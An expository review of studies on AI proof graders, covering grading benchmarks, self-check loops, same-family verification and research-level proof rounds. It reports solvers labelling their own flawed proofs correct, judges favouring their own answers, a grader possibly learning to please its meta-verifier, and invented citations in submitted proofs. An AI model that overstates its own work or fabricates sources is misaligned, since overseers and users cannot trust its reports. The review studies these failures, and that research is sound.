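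Detailed scores help when a grader chooses among several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave the proofs that ProofGrader chose an average of 4.14 points, while the best proof for each problem averaged 4.62. A version of o3 that only labelled each proof correct or incorrect chose proofs worth 2.48 points on average, because it couldn't rank proofs with the same label. Developers can also use detailed scores as a reward when they train solvers.

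ProofGrader still made large errors. When the scores from its repeated runs were far from the human score, it sometimes gave too much credit to solutions that followed the marking scheme's structure or used advanced techniques, even though their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps in justification. In other cases it gave too little credit, for example by deducting points twice for the same flaw.

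### Over-scoring flawed proofs

AI graders often give flawed proofs too many points when they have no reference solution or marking scheme. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro under these conditions on its own solutions to 90 problems from the IMO shortlist, from which the olympiad chooses its problems. It also tested the model on solutions from MathArena, a site that publishes human-graded solutions by many models. The grader read each solution once, listed its errors and gave a score from 0 to 7.

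Its mean absolute error was 1.76 points on the shortlist problems and 2.32 on the MathArena solutions. Giving every solution the average grade would have produced smaller errors, 1.68 and 1.87. Still, the grader's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.60 and 0.67. It often scored the better of two solutions higher, but it was too generous to weaker ones, and most of the excess points went to solutions that deserved between 0 and 4.

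The same grader would have done much better if it had only had to separate essentially correct solutions, worth 5 or more, from the rest. Mahdavi and colleagues explain that a model may be able to recognize a complete proof but struggle to score an incomplete one, because that requires knowing what steps remain. The model may not know how to finish the proof by the method the solution uses, even if it knows another way to solve the problem.

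Their remedy is to give the grader several correct solutions that use different methods. The grader groups these solutions by approach and finds the group closest to the proof. It then breaks that approach into its main ideas, divides seven points among them, and grades the proof. This procedure agreed better with human grades than a single reading did. It requires correct solutions, which the researchers took from an online forum for olympiad problems.

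Graders can over-score proofs even with a marking scheme. The three graders in *Proof or Bluff?* had a marking scheme and a verified solution, but two of them gave about four times as many points as the experts.

### Finding the wrong step

*Hard2Verify* made the task more exact by requiring a verdict on each step. Pandit and colleagues split their 200 solutions into 1,860 steps, of which experts marked 58% correct, and tested 29 graders on them. For each grader, they report balanced accuracy, which is the ordinary average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. They also report the harmonic mean of the two, which falls sharply when either is low.

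We can calculate the two accuracies from the averages, but we can't tell which is for correct steps and which is for wrong ones. The paper reports that weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct. If we assume that all five graders below were more accurate on correct steps than on wrong ones, we get the following rates.

| Grader | Balanced accuracy | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
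|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 88% | 21% |
| o3 | 78.7% | 95% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 98% | 86% |

By this calculation, the five models accept correct steps at similar rates but differ greatly in how often they miss wrong ones. GPT-4.1's approval is almost no evidence that a step is correct, because the model also approves most wrong steps.

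The graders did better on whole solutions, where GPT-5's balanced accuracy rose to 89.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 85.7%. This task is easier because a grader gets credit for rejecting a wrong solution even if it misses the real error and objects to a valid step instead. When Pandit and colleagues asked for the first wrong step, GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 70.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 52.5%. A correct rejection is weak evidence that the grader has understood what is wrong with the proof.

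Some graders had scored higher on easier tests. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained specifically to score steps, earned 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier test made up largely of single-answer problems and solutions by weaker models. It earned 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*.

### A new test in October 2026

Newer work suggests that AI graders still disagree with experts more than experts disagree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) reused the six USA olympiad problems from 2025 to test 20 models as graders on 48 solutions. They made these by adding errors to correct solutions, choosing errors that should reduce the score by a particular number of points. They tested graders both with a reference solution and marking scheme and without either.

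They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. Two experts had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, and 85% of their scores were within one point. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts that closely.

Ospanov and colleagues improved on single readings by having a model write a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then repeatedly rated how fair these defences were, focusing on the grades that looked promising or that it had rated less often. The method's kappa was 26.4% higher than ProofGrader's, and its grading error was 14% lower.

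The test covers only six problems, and its planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make themselves. The problems had also been public for more than a year, so newer models could have seen correct solutions in training. That should have helped the graders, but they still failed to match the experts.

### Grading without a marking scheme

Problems like those in FrontierMath usually come without a marking scheme, so the results without aids are the closest guide to how a grader would do on them. Those results suggest that partial credit would be unreliable, with weak proofs scoring too high. The lack of aids may matter less to a user who only needs to know whether a proof is right, since giving graders the official solution made little difference to such verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus.

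The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations for that last result. The grader may be able to find errors in a proof without knowing how to solve the problem, in which case the ability should carry over to problems that no one has solved. Or it may already have known the official solution from its training data, or been able to find a solution itself. Then being given one would add little on olympiad problems, but the grader would have no solution of its own to rely on for unpublished research-level problems.

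If the final answer is known, a program could first remove every solution that gets it wrong. The grader would then have to find bad arguments among solutions with the right answer, without a wrong answer as a clue. The studies above don't report separate error rates for these solutions.

Even if a grader were as accurate on harder problems, the solutions it approved would be less likely to be right, because right solutions are rarer. For whole solutions in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5's accuracies on right and wrong solutions work out at about 94% and 86%, though not necessarily in that order. In a batch where only 10% of solutions are right, about 42% of those it approved would be right if its accuracy on wrong solutions is 86%, and about 60% if it is 94%. The first tests on more advanced proofs give little reason to expect the same accuracy. *QEDBENCH*, which covers university-level problems,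 found that several graders accepted flawed proofs at high rates.

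## In late 2025, same-family checks are tested for independence

When there is no marking scheme, the simplest option is to have the solver grade its own work. This needs no second model, and the solver can use any errors it finds to revise its proof. Two projects from 2025 achieved excellent competition results this way, but other studies from the same year found that models often accept their own mistakes and those of related models.

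### Training a grader, a checker for the grader, and a solver

Shao and colleagues began building DeepSeekMath-V2 with 17,503 proof problems from the olympiad website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample at 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then trained a grader by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. The grader had to list the flaws in each proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score.

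With this reward, a grader can earn full marks for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaw. Mathematicians therefore rated a sample of the grader's criticisms, and the researchers used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, some of that rise may only reflect the grader learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

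Next came the solver, which earned the grader's score as its reward. When the solver had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment:

reward = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*t* − *s*|)*m*.

Here *s* is the grader's score for the proof, *t* is the solver's own score for it, and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the solver's self-criticism. If *m* is 1, a correct proof that the solver scores as 1 gets the full reward of 1, while a worthless proof gets 0.24 if the solver scores it as 0 and nothing if the solver scores it as 1. The solver therefore gets a higher reward for admitting failure than for claiming that a bad proof is correct, though much less than for a correct proof.

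As the solver improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the grader needed new training examples. The researchers automated the labelling:

1. The grader reads each proof many times.
2. Whenever a reading reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses the report several times, and a majority decides whether it stands.
3. If enough of the readings with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
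4. If no reported flaw stands in any reading, the proof gets the label 1. Proofs that fit neither case go to experts or out of the dataset.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labels. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks. But if a proof contains an error that the grader never detects, the procedure labels the proof as correct, and the next grader trains on that label. The solver and grader are also closely related, because in each round the solver starts as a copy of the grader, and from the second round the grader starts from a model trained to do both jobs.

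For the competitions, the final model both wrote and graded the proofs. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and graded each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 gradings or 16 rounds had passed. Experts marked the results. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 IMO, 4 of the 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (with partial credit on a fifth), and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

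Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of all the fully solved problems passed all 64 readings, and that the model usually identified real flaws in its own attempts at the other problems. This is good evidence that the training worked. But the model fully solved all but 4 of the 24 problems, and 4 is too few to estimate how often it would pass a wrong proof.

Some of the project's other results are weaker evidence. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, repeated revision improved the proofs, and the proofs the solver rated highest scored well above average. But those scores came from the project's own grader, and the solver's training had rewarded it for predicting that grader's verdicts. The results show that the two models agree, but they could also agree on a wrong proof.

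### The solve-check-revise loop

A developer can also build a self-check from prompts alone. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop that they first tried on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One model does every step:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt demands rigour and tells it to present a partial result if it can't find a complete proof.
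2. It reviews and improves the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt, so this step gives it a fresh allowance.
3. Under a new prompt, it acts as a grader and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, such as a false calculation, from gaps in justification.
4. It can then review the report and delete mistaken complaints. This step is optional.
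5. It revises the solution and goes back to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes five readings in a row, and gives up if serious problems persist.

With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 IMO. (The paper gives this as 85.7%, but 5 out of 6 is 83.3%.) In an earlier MathArena test, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the best one for human marking, and they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. Both methods rely on the model's judgement of its own work, so this suggests that criticism is more useful for revising a solution than for choosing one.

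The IMO result doesn't show how likely an accepted solution is to be right, because Huang and Yang ran the loop as many times as they needed to get a correct solution. MathArena got better evidence by running the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. The loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%.

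Huang and Yang write that the grader seldom misses critical errors, and that a few more readings would very likely catch any it missed. They base this on long experience with the grader and did not measure its error rates.

Whether more readings help depends on why the grader misses errors. Suppose it passes 20% of wrong solutions in a single reading. If every wrong solution has the same 20% chance of passing each time, only about 1 in 3,000 will pass all five of five readings. But the single-reading pass rate would also be 20% if 15% of wrong solutions contained an error the grader never notices and the rest each had about a 6% chance of passing. In that case, 15% of wrong solutions would pass every reading, whether there were five or 64.

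Huang and Yang suggest using several models together, since one may catch an error that another misses.

### When does a second model help?

Lu and colleagues compared self-checks with checks by other models. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 21 were post-trained and 16 were base models. The paper's setup description mentions only 12 base models, all Qwen models, but the full list in its appendix adds four from Llama.

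The nine tasks were:

- two sets of school mathematics: the word problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of AIME
- three kinds of generated puzzle: completing a Sudoku with 12 blanks, multiplying 4×4 matrices, and choosing true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula
- four sets of questions about common sense or specialist knowledge: CSQA, GPQA, and the science and social-science parts of MMLU.

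Each grader received the problem and the solver's response, without an answer key. It reasoned step by step and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". A program determined whether the solver's final answer was right. The researchers averaged the results separately for self-checks, same-family checks and cross-family checks.

Their main measure is verifier gain:

gain = precision − solver accuracy.

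Solver accuracy is the share of solutions that are right before grading, so the difference, or gain, is the grader's contribution. If a grader passes 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, the gain is 27 percentage points when 60% of the solutions are right, but only about 3 when 1% are. A grader that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

Verifier gain is the expected improvement from drawing new solutions until the grader accepts one, with no limit on the number of draws. Lu and colleagues tested how well it predicts actual improvement, using all 144 solver-grader pairings of 12 post-trained models and allowing up to ten draws per problem. It predicted the improvement well, and better with ten draws than with three.

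Models that solved more problems were also more accurate graders overall. But they wrongly accepted solutions from themselves or their own family more often, and solutions from other families slightly less often. Self-checks had the smallest gains. For the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gains were minimal in self-checks, larger in same-family checks and largest in cross-family checks.

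Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain little from a self-check because they already check themselves while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can find, those left are ones it tends to miss, and it will miss many of them again in a self-check. The explanation is plausible, but a word search is a crude test, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

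Some of the study's cross-family advantage may also come from easier errors and weaker solvers. When a strong model checks its own solutions, it grades a strong solver's errors, which are probably harder to spot. Its cross-family average includes solutions from much weaker models. A strong solver also leaves less room for improvement. If 90% of its solutions are right, no grader can add more than 10 percentage points. Same-family checks have the same problem, because strong graders mostly come from strong families. A cleaner test would give every grader the same solutions.

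The effect of post-training is open to the same objection. Post-training raised the solving accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% on average and that of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. It also made both groups more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. They gained less from checking their own work but became more useful for checking other families' work.

To find out whether graders favour solutions like their own, Lu and colleagues measured how similar each pair of models' solutions were, using a program that turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong solutions the grader accepted, both within families and across them. Across families, greater similarity was also associated with a lower gain. Solutions can be similar because they share a style or because they contain the same mistake, so this result doesn't identify the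 cause.

The study probably understates how closely related some of its cross-family pairs are. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model, so when a Qwen model checks one of them, both derive from a common earlier model.

There are larger obstacles to applying the results to research mathematics. The models were small by the standards of 2026 and could write at most 8,192 tokens, less than 1% of FrontierMath's current budget. All the tasks had answers that a program could check, so the study counted a solution with a right answer and a bad argument as right, and counted it as a mistake if a grader rejected that solution for its reasoning. Gains were higher on mathematics and logic than on questions that depend on recalling facts. Research mathematics needs both kinds of ability, so it isn't clear which result applies.

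### Models from different developers share errors too

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

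| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option, average over pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong options | 13% | 33% |
| Extra agreement if the developer is the same | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two unrelated students would agree more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, all the models that give the right answer appear to share an error.

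On Helm, two models from the same developer agreed slightly more than other pairs, but accuracy mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement, over twice the effect of a shared developer. On Hugging Face, by contrast, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture another 7.6, while accuracy added only about 1.4. Choosing a grader from another company may therefore help, but two highly accurate models from different companies can still share many errors.

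Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the other models. Each judge gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted every wrong answer that it had also given. It scored more accurate models too low because it rejected their right answers wherever its own were wrong. Shared errors were enough to cause the inflation, and a preference for familiar reasoning could not have caused it because the judge never read an argument.

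In a study by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the judges did read the answers. Nine models judged 39 others on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges had no answer key and said only whether each response was right. The researchers measured how similar two models were from their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions, using a formula of the form

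similarity = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is how often the models agree and *e* is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. In the simplest version, models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions, so if they actually agreed on 91%, their similarity would be 0.5. The version in the study also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

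The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a capable model deserves a high score and also tends to resemble a capable judge. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine. This partly answers the objection to Lu's comparison, since every judge marked the same models and the analysis accounted for the models' accuracy.

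Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's responses correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The judge ranked the two models in the wrong order and accepted far more answers from both than would be expected from those scores.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models in groups of similar ability. Mistakes overlapped more in the more capable groups, even between models from different developers. If that trend has continued, cross-family checks have become less independent as models have improved. But the study predates the leading models of 2026, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that similarity causes the judges' bias.

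### Do models prefer their own answers?

A model that prefers its own answer may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified preference from bias. Eleven judges each compared their own responses with those of seven other models, picking the better response in each pair or declaring a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for whichever response came first.

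On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Qwen2.5-72B was usually right when it preferred its own response. When exactly one of the two responses was correct and it chose its own, its own was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But when its own response was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because the model's own response was seldom the wrong one. Suppose that in 100 comparisons with exactly one right answer, its response is right in 96 and wrong in 4. If it always chooses its own response when that is right, and 86% of the time when it is wrong, it will choose itself about 99.4 times and be right in 96 of them, or about 96.6%. A model that always chose its own response without reading either one would be right 96% of the time, so nearly all the reliability comes from the model's skill as a solver rather than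 from the comparison.

Better solvers were generally better judges, but they also tended to be more biased towards their own answers in the few cases where those answers were wrong. Judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict showed less of this bias.

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem and so can't tell which answer is right, rather than because it prefers its own work. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement as often as its own, they concluded that authorship made no difference.

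They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed either no preference for the judge's own answers or a preference against them. Uncertainty about hard questions had accounted for much of the apparent self-preference. They also found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias.

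Some bias remained, and in one set of results it was greater for larger models. On AlpacaEval, a test of how helpful responses are, Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or fewer had no excess preference for their own inferior answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. AlpacaEval's questions are open-ended, so the pattern may not hold for mathematics.

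The control matters more for explaining the bias than for deciding whether to trust a verdict. A judge that accepts wrong answers to hard problems, no matter who wrote the answers, is still unreliable on its own work. The result suggests that hiding the author's identity would often not fix the problem.

Newer tests include some of the leading models of 2026, but they don't measure how often judges accept incorrect mathematical proofs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) covers ten models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As its title indicates, telling a judge who wrote an answer can bias it in either direction. A proof grader doesn't need that information, so users can avoid this bias by leaving it out.

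The evidence on family preference is less consistent. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. In 9 of the 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge showed a preference for the related model. That is weak evidence, since 12 coin tosses would give at least 9 heads about 7% of the time. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that did find such a preference. It proposes recording the probability each judge assigns to the text of a response, to check how much of the effect depends on familiarity.

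### Why related models miss the same errors

The studies measure the overlap between models in different ways, and at least three causes could produce it. They call for different remedies.

Related models may share gaps and errors in knowledge, such as a false lemma that both accept. Kim and colleagues' experiment, which used one model's answers as the answer key, shows the effect of shared errors most directly. A grader with different knowledge, a reference solution, or a calculation that tests the lemma on small cases could help. Giving the same model a different prompt is less likely to help if it lacks the necessary knowledge.

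Both models may also misread the problem in the same way. Suppose a problem asks how many ways there are to colour the corners of a square with two colours, and its author counts rotations of a colouring as the same, so the intended answer is 6. A solver that counts rotations separately gets 16 without making a mistake in any step. A grader that reads the problem the same way will pass the solution even if it checks every step carefully. To detect this, a user could have the grader write down its interpretation of the problem before it sees the solution, or give different graders differently worded versions. The experiments above don't isolate misreading as a cause, and ambiguous wording can also mislead unrelated models and people.

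Finally, a grader may be less critical of reasoning that resembles its own, even when it could find the error. Lu's similarity results and the bias that remained after Roytburg's control are consistent with this, but neither rules out other explanations. One could test this directly by rewriting a wrong proof in another style while keeping the same mathematical steps. If the grader then found the error, the style must have affected the first verdict. If not, a shared gap or misreading would be more likely.

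Cross-family checks can reduce all three effects, but the accuracy trends in Kim's and Goel's studies suggest that they won't remove them.

### What a second approval is worth

If 300 of 1,000 solutions are right, and a grader passes 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones, it accepts 270 right solutions and 140 wrong ones. Its approval therefore raises the chance that a solution is right from 30% to 66%.

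A second grader could then check those 410 solutions. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, confidence that a solution passed by both is correct rises to 90%. But the second grader might instead share most of the first one's mistakes, passing 80% of the wrong solutions among the 410 and 95% of the right ones.

| Approved by | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Chance that an approved solution is right |
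|---|---|---|---|
| First grader only | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| First grader and an independent second | 243 | 28 | 90% |
| First grader and a dependent second | about 257 | 112 | 70% |

The dependent grader's approval is much weaker evidence that a solution is right than the independent grader's, because the dependent grader also accepts most of the wrong solutions. It would look like the better grader if we counted only how many right solutions each one accepted.

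An independent approval multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 4.5, but a dependent one multiplies them by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Even if each further dependent approval raised the odds by the same factor, it would take about nine to match one independent approval. Later ones would probably add less, because the wrong solutions that remain are the ones these graders are least likely to reject.

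A rejection from the dependent grader is more informative. It rejects 28 of the 140 wrong solutions and about 13 of the 270 right ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections are correct. A user with only a same-family grader could reasonably take its rejections seriously but give its approvals little weight.

To find out which row of the table applies, a user needs solutions that experts have marked. Among the wrong solutions that the first grader passed, the user measures the share that the second grader also passes. The second grader's overall false acceptance rate can't replace this figure, because it includes errors that the first grader would have caught. The calculation can apply even when there is only one separate grader. If the solver checks its work before presenting it, as Qwen3 and DeepSeek often seem to do, that check is the first approval, and a later check by the same model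 or a related model is the second. OpenAI used ChatGPT for this kind of later check on its First Proof attempts in 2026.

The same reasoning explains how self-checking can produce much better solutions even though its approval is weak evidence that any particular one is right. Suppose a solve-check-revise loop starts with 300 right solutions out of 1,000, then finds and repairs the errors in 350 of the wrong ones. This more than doubles the number of right solutions, to 650. The other 350 contain errors that the model failed to find. If it approves all 1,000, each approved solution has a 65% chance of being right, the same as without the final approval. All of the improvement came from the revisions, and the verifier gain of the last check is zero.

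## From January 2026, graders are tried on university and research mathematics

Competition problems come with official solutions, and many people can grade them. A research problem may have no known solution, and sometimes only a few specialists can judge a proof. In 2026 several groups used AI graders on such problems or measured how well the graders did.

### Google screens 700 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them that lists which are still open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a Google study of 700 conjectures labelled "Open" in the database. AI screened the candidate solutions, and human experts then evaluated those that remained. The study counted 13 problems as addressed. The AI produced apparently new solutions to 5 of them on its own and found existing solutions to the other 8 in the literature.

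The candidates came from Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think. One part of Aletheia generates a solution, a second verifies it, and a third revises it. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the agent repeats this cycle until it reaches a reliable conclusion. This is much the same design as Huang and Yang's olympiad loop, and the verifier's approval is a self-check or close to one.

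Thirteen successes in 700 is less than 2%. If Aletheia had written one solution per problem and 13 were right, a grader that passed 20% of wrong solutions and rejected 10% of right ones would have cut the experts' reading from 700 solutions to about 149, of which only about 12 were right.

The experts also had to check for solutions that were right only under an unintended reading of the problem. Erdős problems are often stated in a sentence or two, and a missing condition can make the problem trivial. A grader that compares the proof with the problem as written has no reason to reject such a solution. A very short solution to a problem that has been open for decades is a reason to suspect that the problem is misstated.

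A correct solution may also already be known. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026. Another AI system translated the proofs into Lean. One of the problems, number 397, turned out to be from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another, number 728, had been open but was minor and could be solved with known methods. Neither a grader nor Lean can detect that a valid proof already exists, because that requires searching the literature.

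### First Proof's first round

First Proof is a project by research mathematicians to test AI on questions from their own work. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published the first round's ten questions in *First Proof*. They had solved the questions but never posted them online or discussed them in public, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. They released their solutions encrypted and revealed them on 13 February, after the public had had about a week to try the questions with any AI system.

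The team tried about 20 questions on Gemini and GPT models before choosing the ten. The best public systems struggled with many of them when given a single attempt. The team set no marking scheme, because a question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples, and wrote that only human experts could assess the answers for now.

They also did not grade the solutions that other people submitted. Participants discussed these online, and any consensus was informal. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving six of the ten problems, but First Proof gave no official score that could confirm this.

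OpenAI at first trusted one of its proofs and later judged it wrong, which shows how hard such proofs can be to judge. It had used ChatGPT partly for verification, but it isn't known whether ChatGPT checked this proof or what verdict it gave. If ChatGPT passed the proof, then a model from the solver's own family accepted a wrong proof. If it never read the proof, or if people overruled its objection, the mistake is little evidence about how reliable AI graders are.

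### Thirty referees grade the second round

The second round, in June 2026, had formal grading. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 mathematicians as referees, who each received modest research funding. The organizers had first tried the problems on several public models, which solved none of them.

Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. An editorial board then gave it one of four grades:

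- essentially flawless, with disagreements only about style
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair
- reject, for a strategy that is not clearly salvageable.

Referees chose between minor and major revisions by asking whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without a second review. They could not grade a correct and comprehensible solution below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations. The first two grades therefore amount to a pass.

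| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions because of a technical failure on OpenAI's servers, and its cost figure excludes the missing problem. Technical faults also disrupted some of Momus's runs.

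The first two systems are harnesses (programs that call a model many times), and both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed on when asked directly. The UCLA harness got passing grades on five problems, the same number as ChatGPT, at about 41 times the cost. Calling a model repeatedly can therefore produce better proofs, but not reliably.

The organizers did not compare the referees with AI graders, so the round gives no error rates for AI grading. But it produced a public set of research proofs with expert reports, and others have since tested graders on that set.

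At least 5 of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete. This share is higher than in the Open Proof Corpus, where about 7% of incorrect solutions included one, though 19 is a small sample. A grader can reject such a solution by reading that statement. In other rejected solutions, the claims went far beyond what was proved.

### Why research proofs are harder to grade

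Many of the errors in the second round involved citations. Problem 4 asked for a proof about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was practically the same as the statement to be proved, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem. Every later step was easy and correct, so a grader that checked only the logic would find nothing wrong.

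Other citations were wrong in subtler ways. On a problem about a random process, ChatGPT cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that it may fail on a set of measure zero. The rest of the proof relied on the stronger claim. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

A claim can be true even when the citations for it are wrong. ProofCouncil cited two sources for a fact about matroids, which are structures that generalize linear independence. One source proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the board rejected it. A grader could easily have accepted the claim because it was plausible.

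The harnesses' citation checks missed many errors. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, checks citations in a separate step. It first compares the statements cited from earlier work with the originals. Three runs of GPT-5.5 then judge the proof, which passes if at least two approve. The citation check should catch an invented theorem, but the three runs use the same model and may make the same error.

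Referees also found that solutions tended to work through the routine parts in great detail and rush the hardest step. In one solution to the matroid problem, ChatGPT treated easy material at length, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. A grader that checks such a solution step by step would find many correct steps and one that is merely short, so it has to identify the short step as the one that contains most of the difficulty.

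On a problem about sums of random variables, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both relied on a lemma comparing weighted sums with simpler averages, and neither cited a source that contained it. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA version and noticed that a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's lemma would imply a version of an open conjecture. This is a strong reason to doubt an argument that treats the lemma as known, but only a reader who knows the conjecture would notice.

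Some errors are much easier to find with the right test. In Momus's attempt at Guth's problem, two inequalities on the first page could not hold at every size, because multiplying all the lengths by *c* multiplied one side by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵. An expert can check the scaling in a minute, but a grader that only follows the argument line by line may never do so.

Graders can also reject a correct proof because they don't share its conventions. One correct solution used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees inferred its meaning from the problem and accepted the argument, but a stricter reader could have called the missing definition a gap. Specialists often omit steps that everyone in their field knows, and a grader has to distinguish these from steps the author could not prove.

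### Proofs of false statements

Momus twice tried to prove a false statement because it had chosen the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. MathArena's BrokenArXiv tests for this failure by asking models to prove false statements, and models have claimed to prove them.

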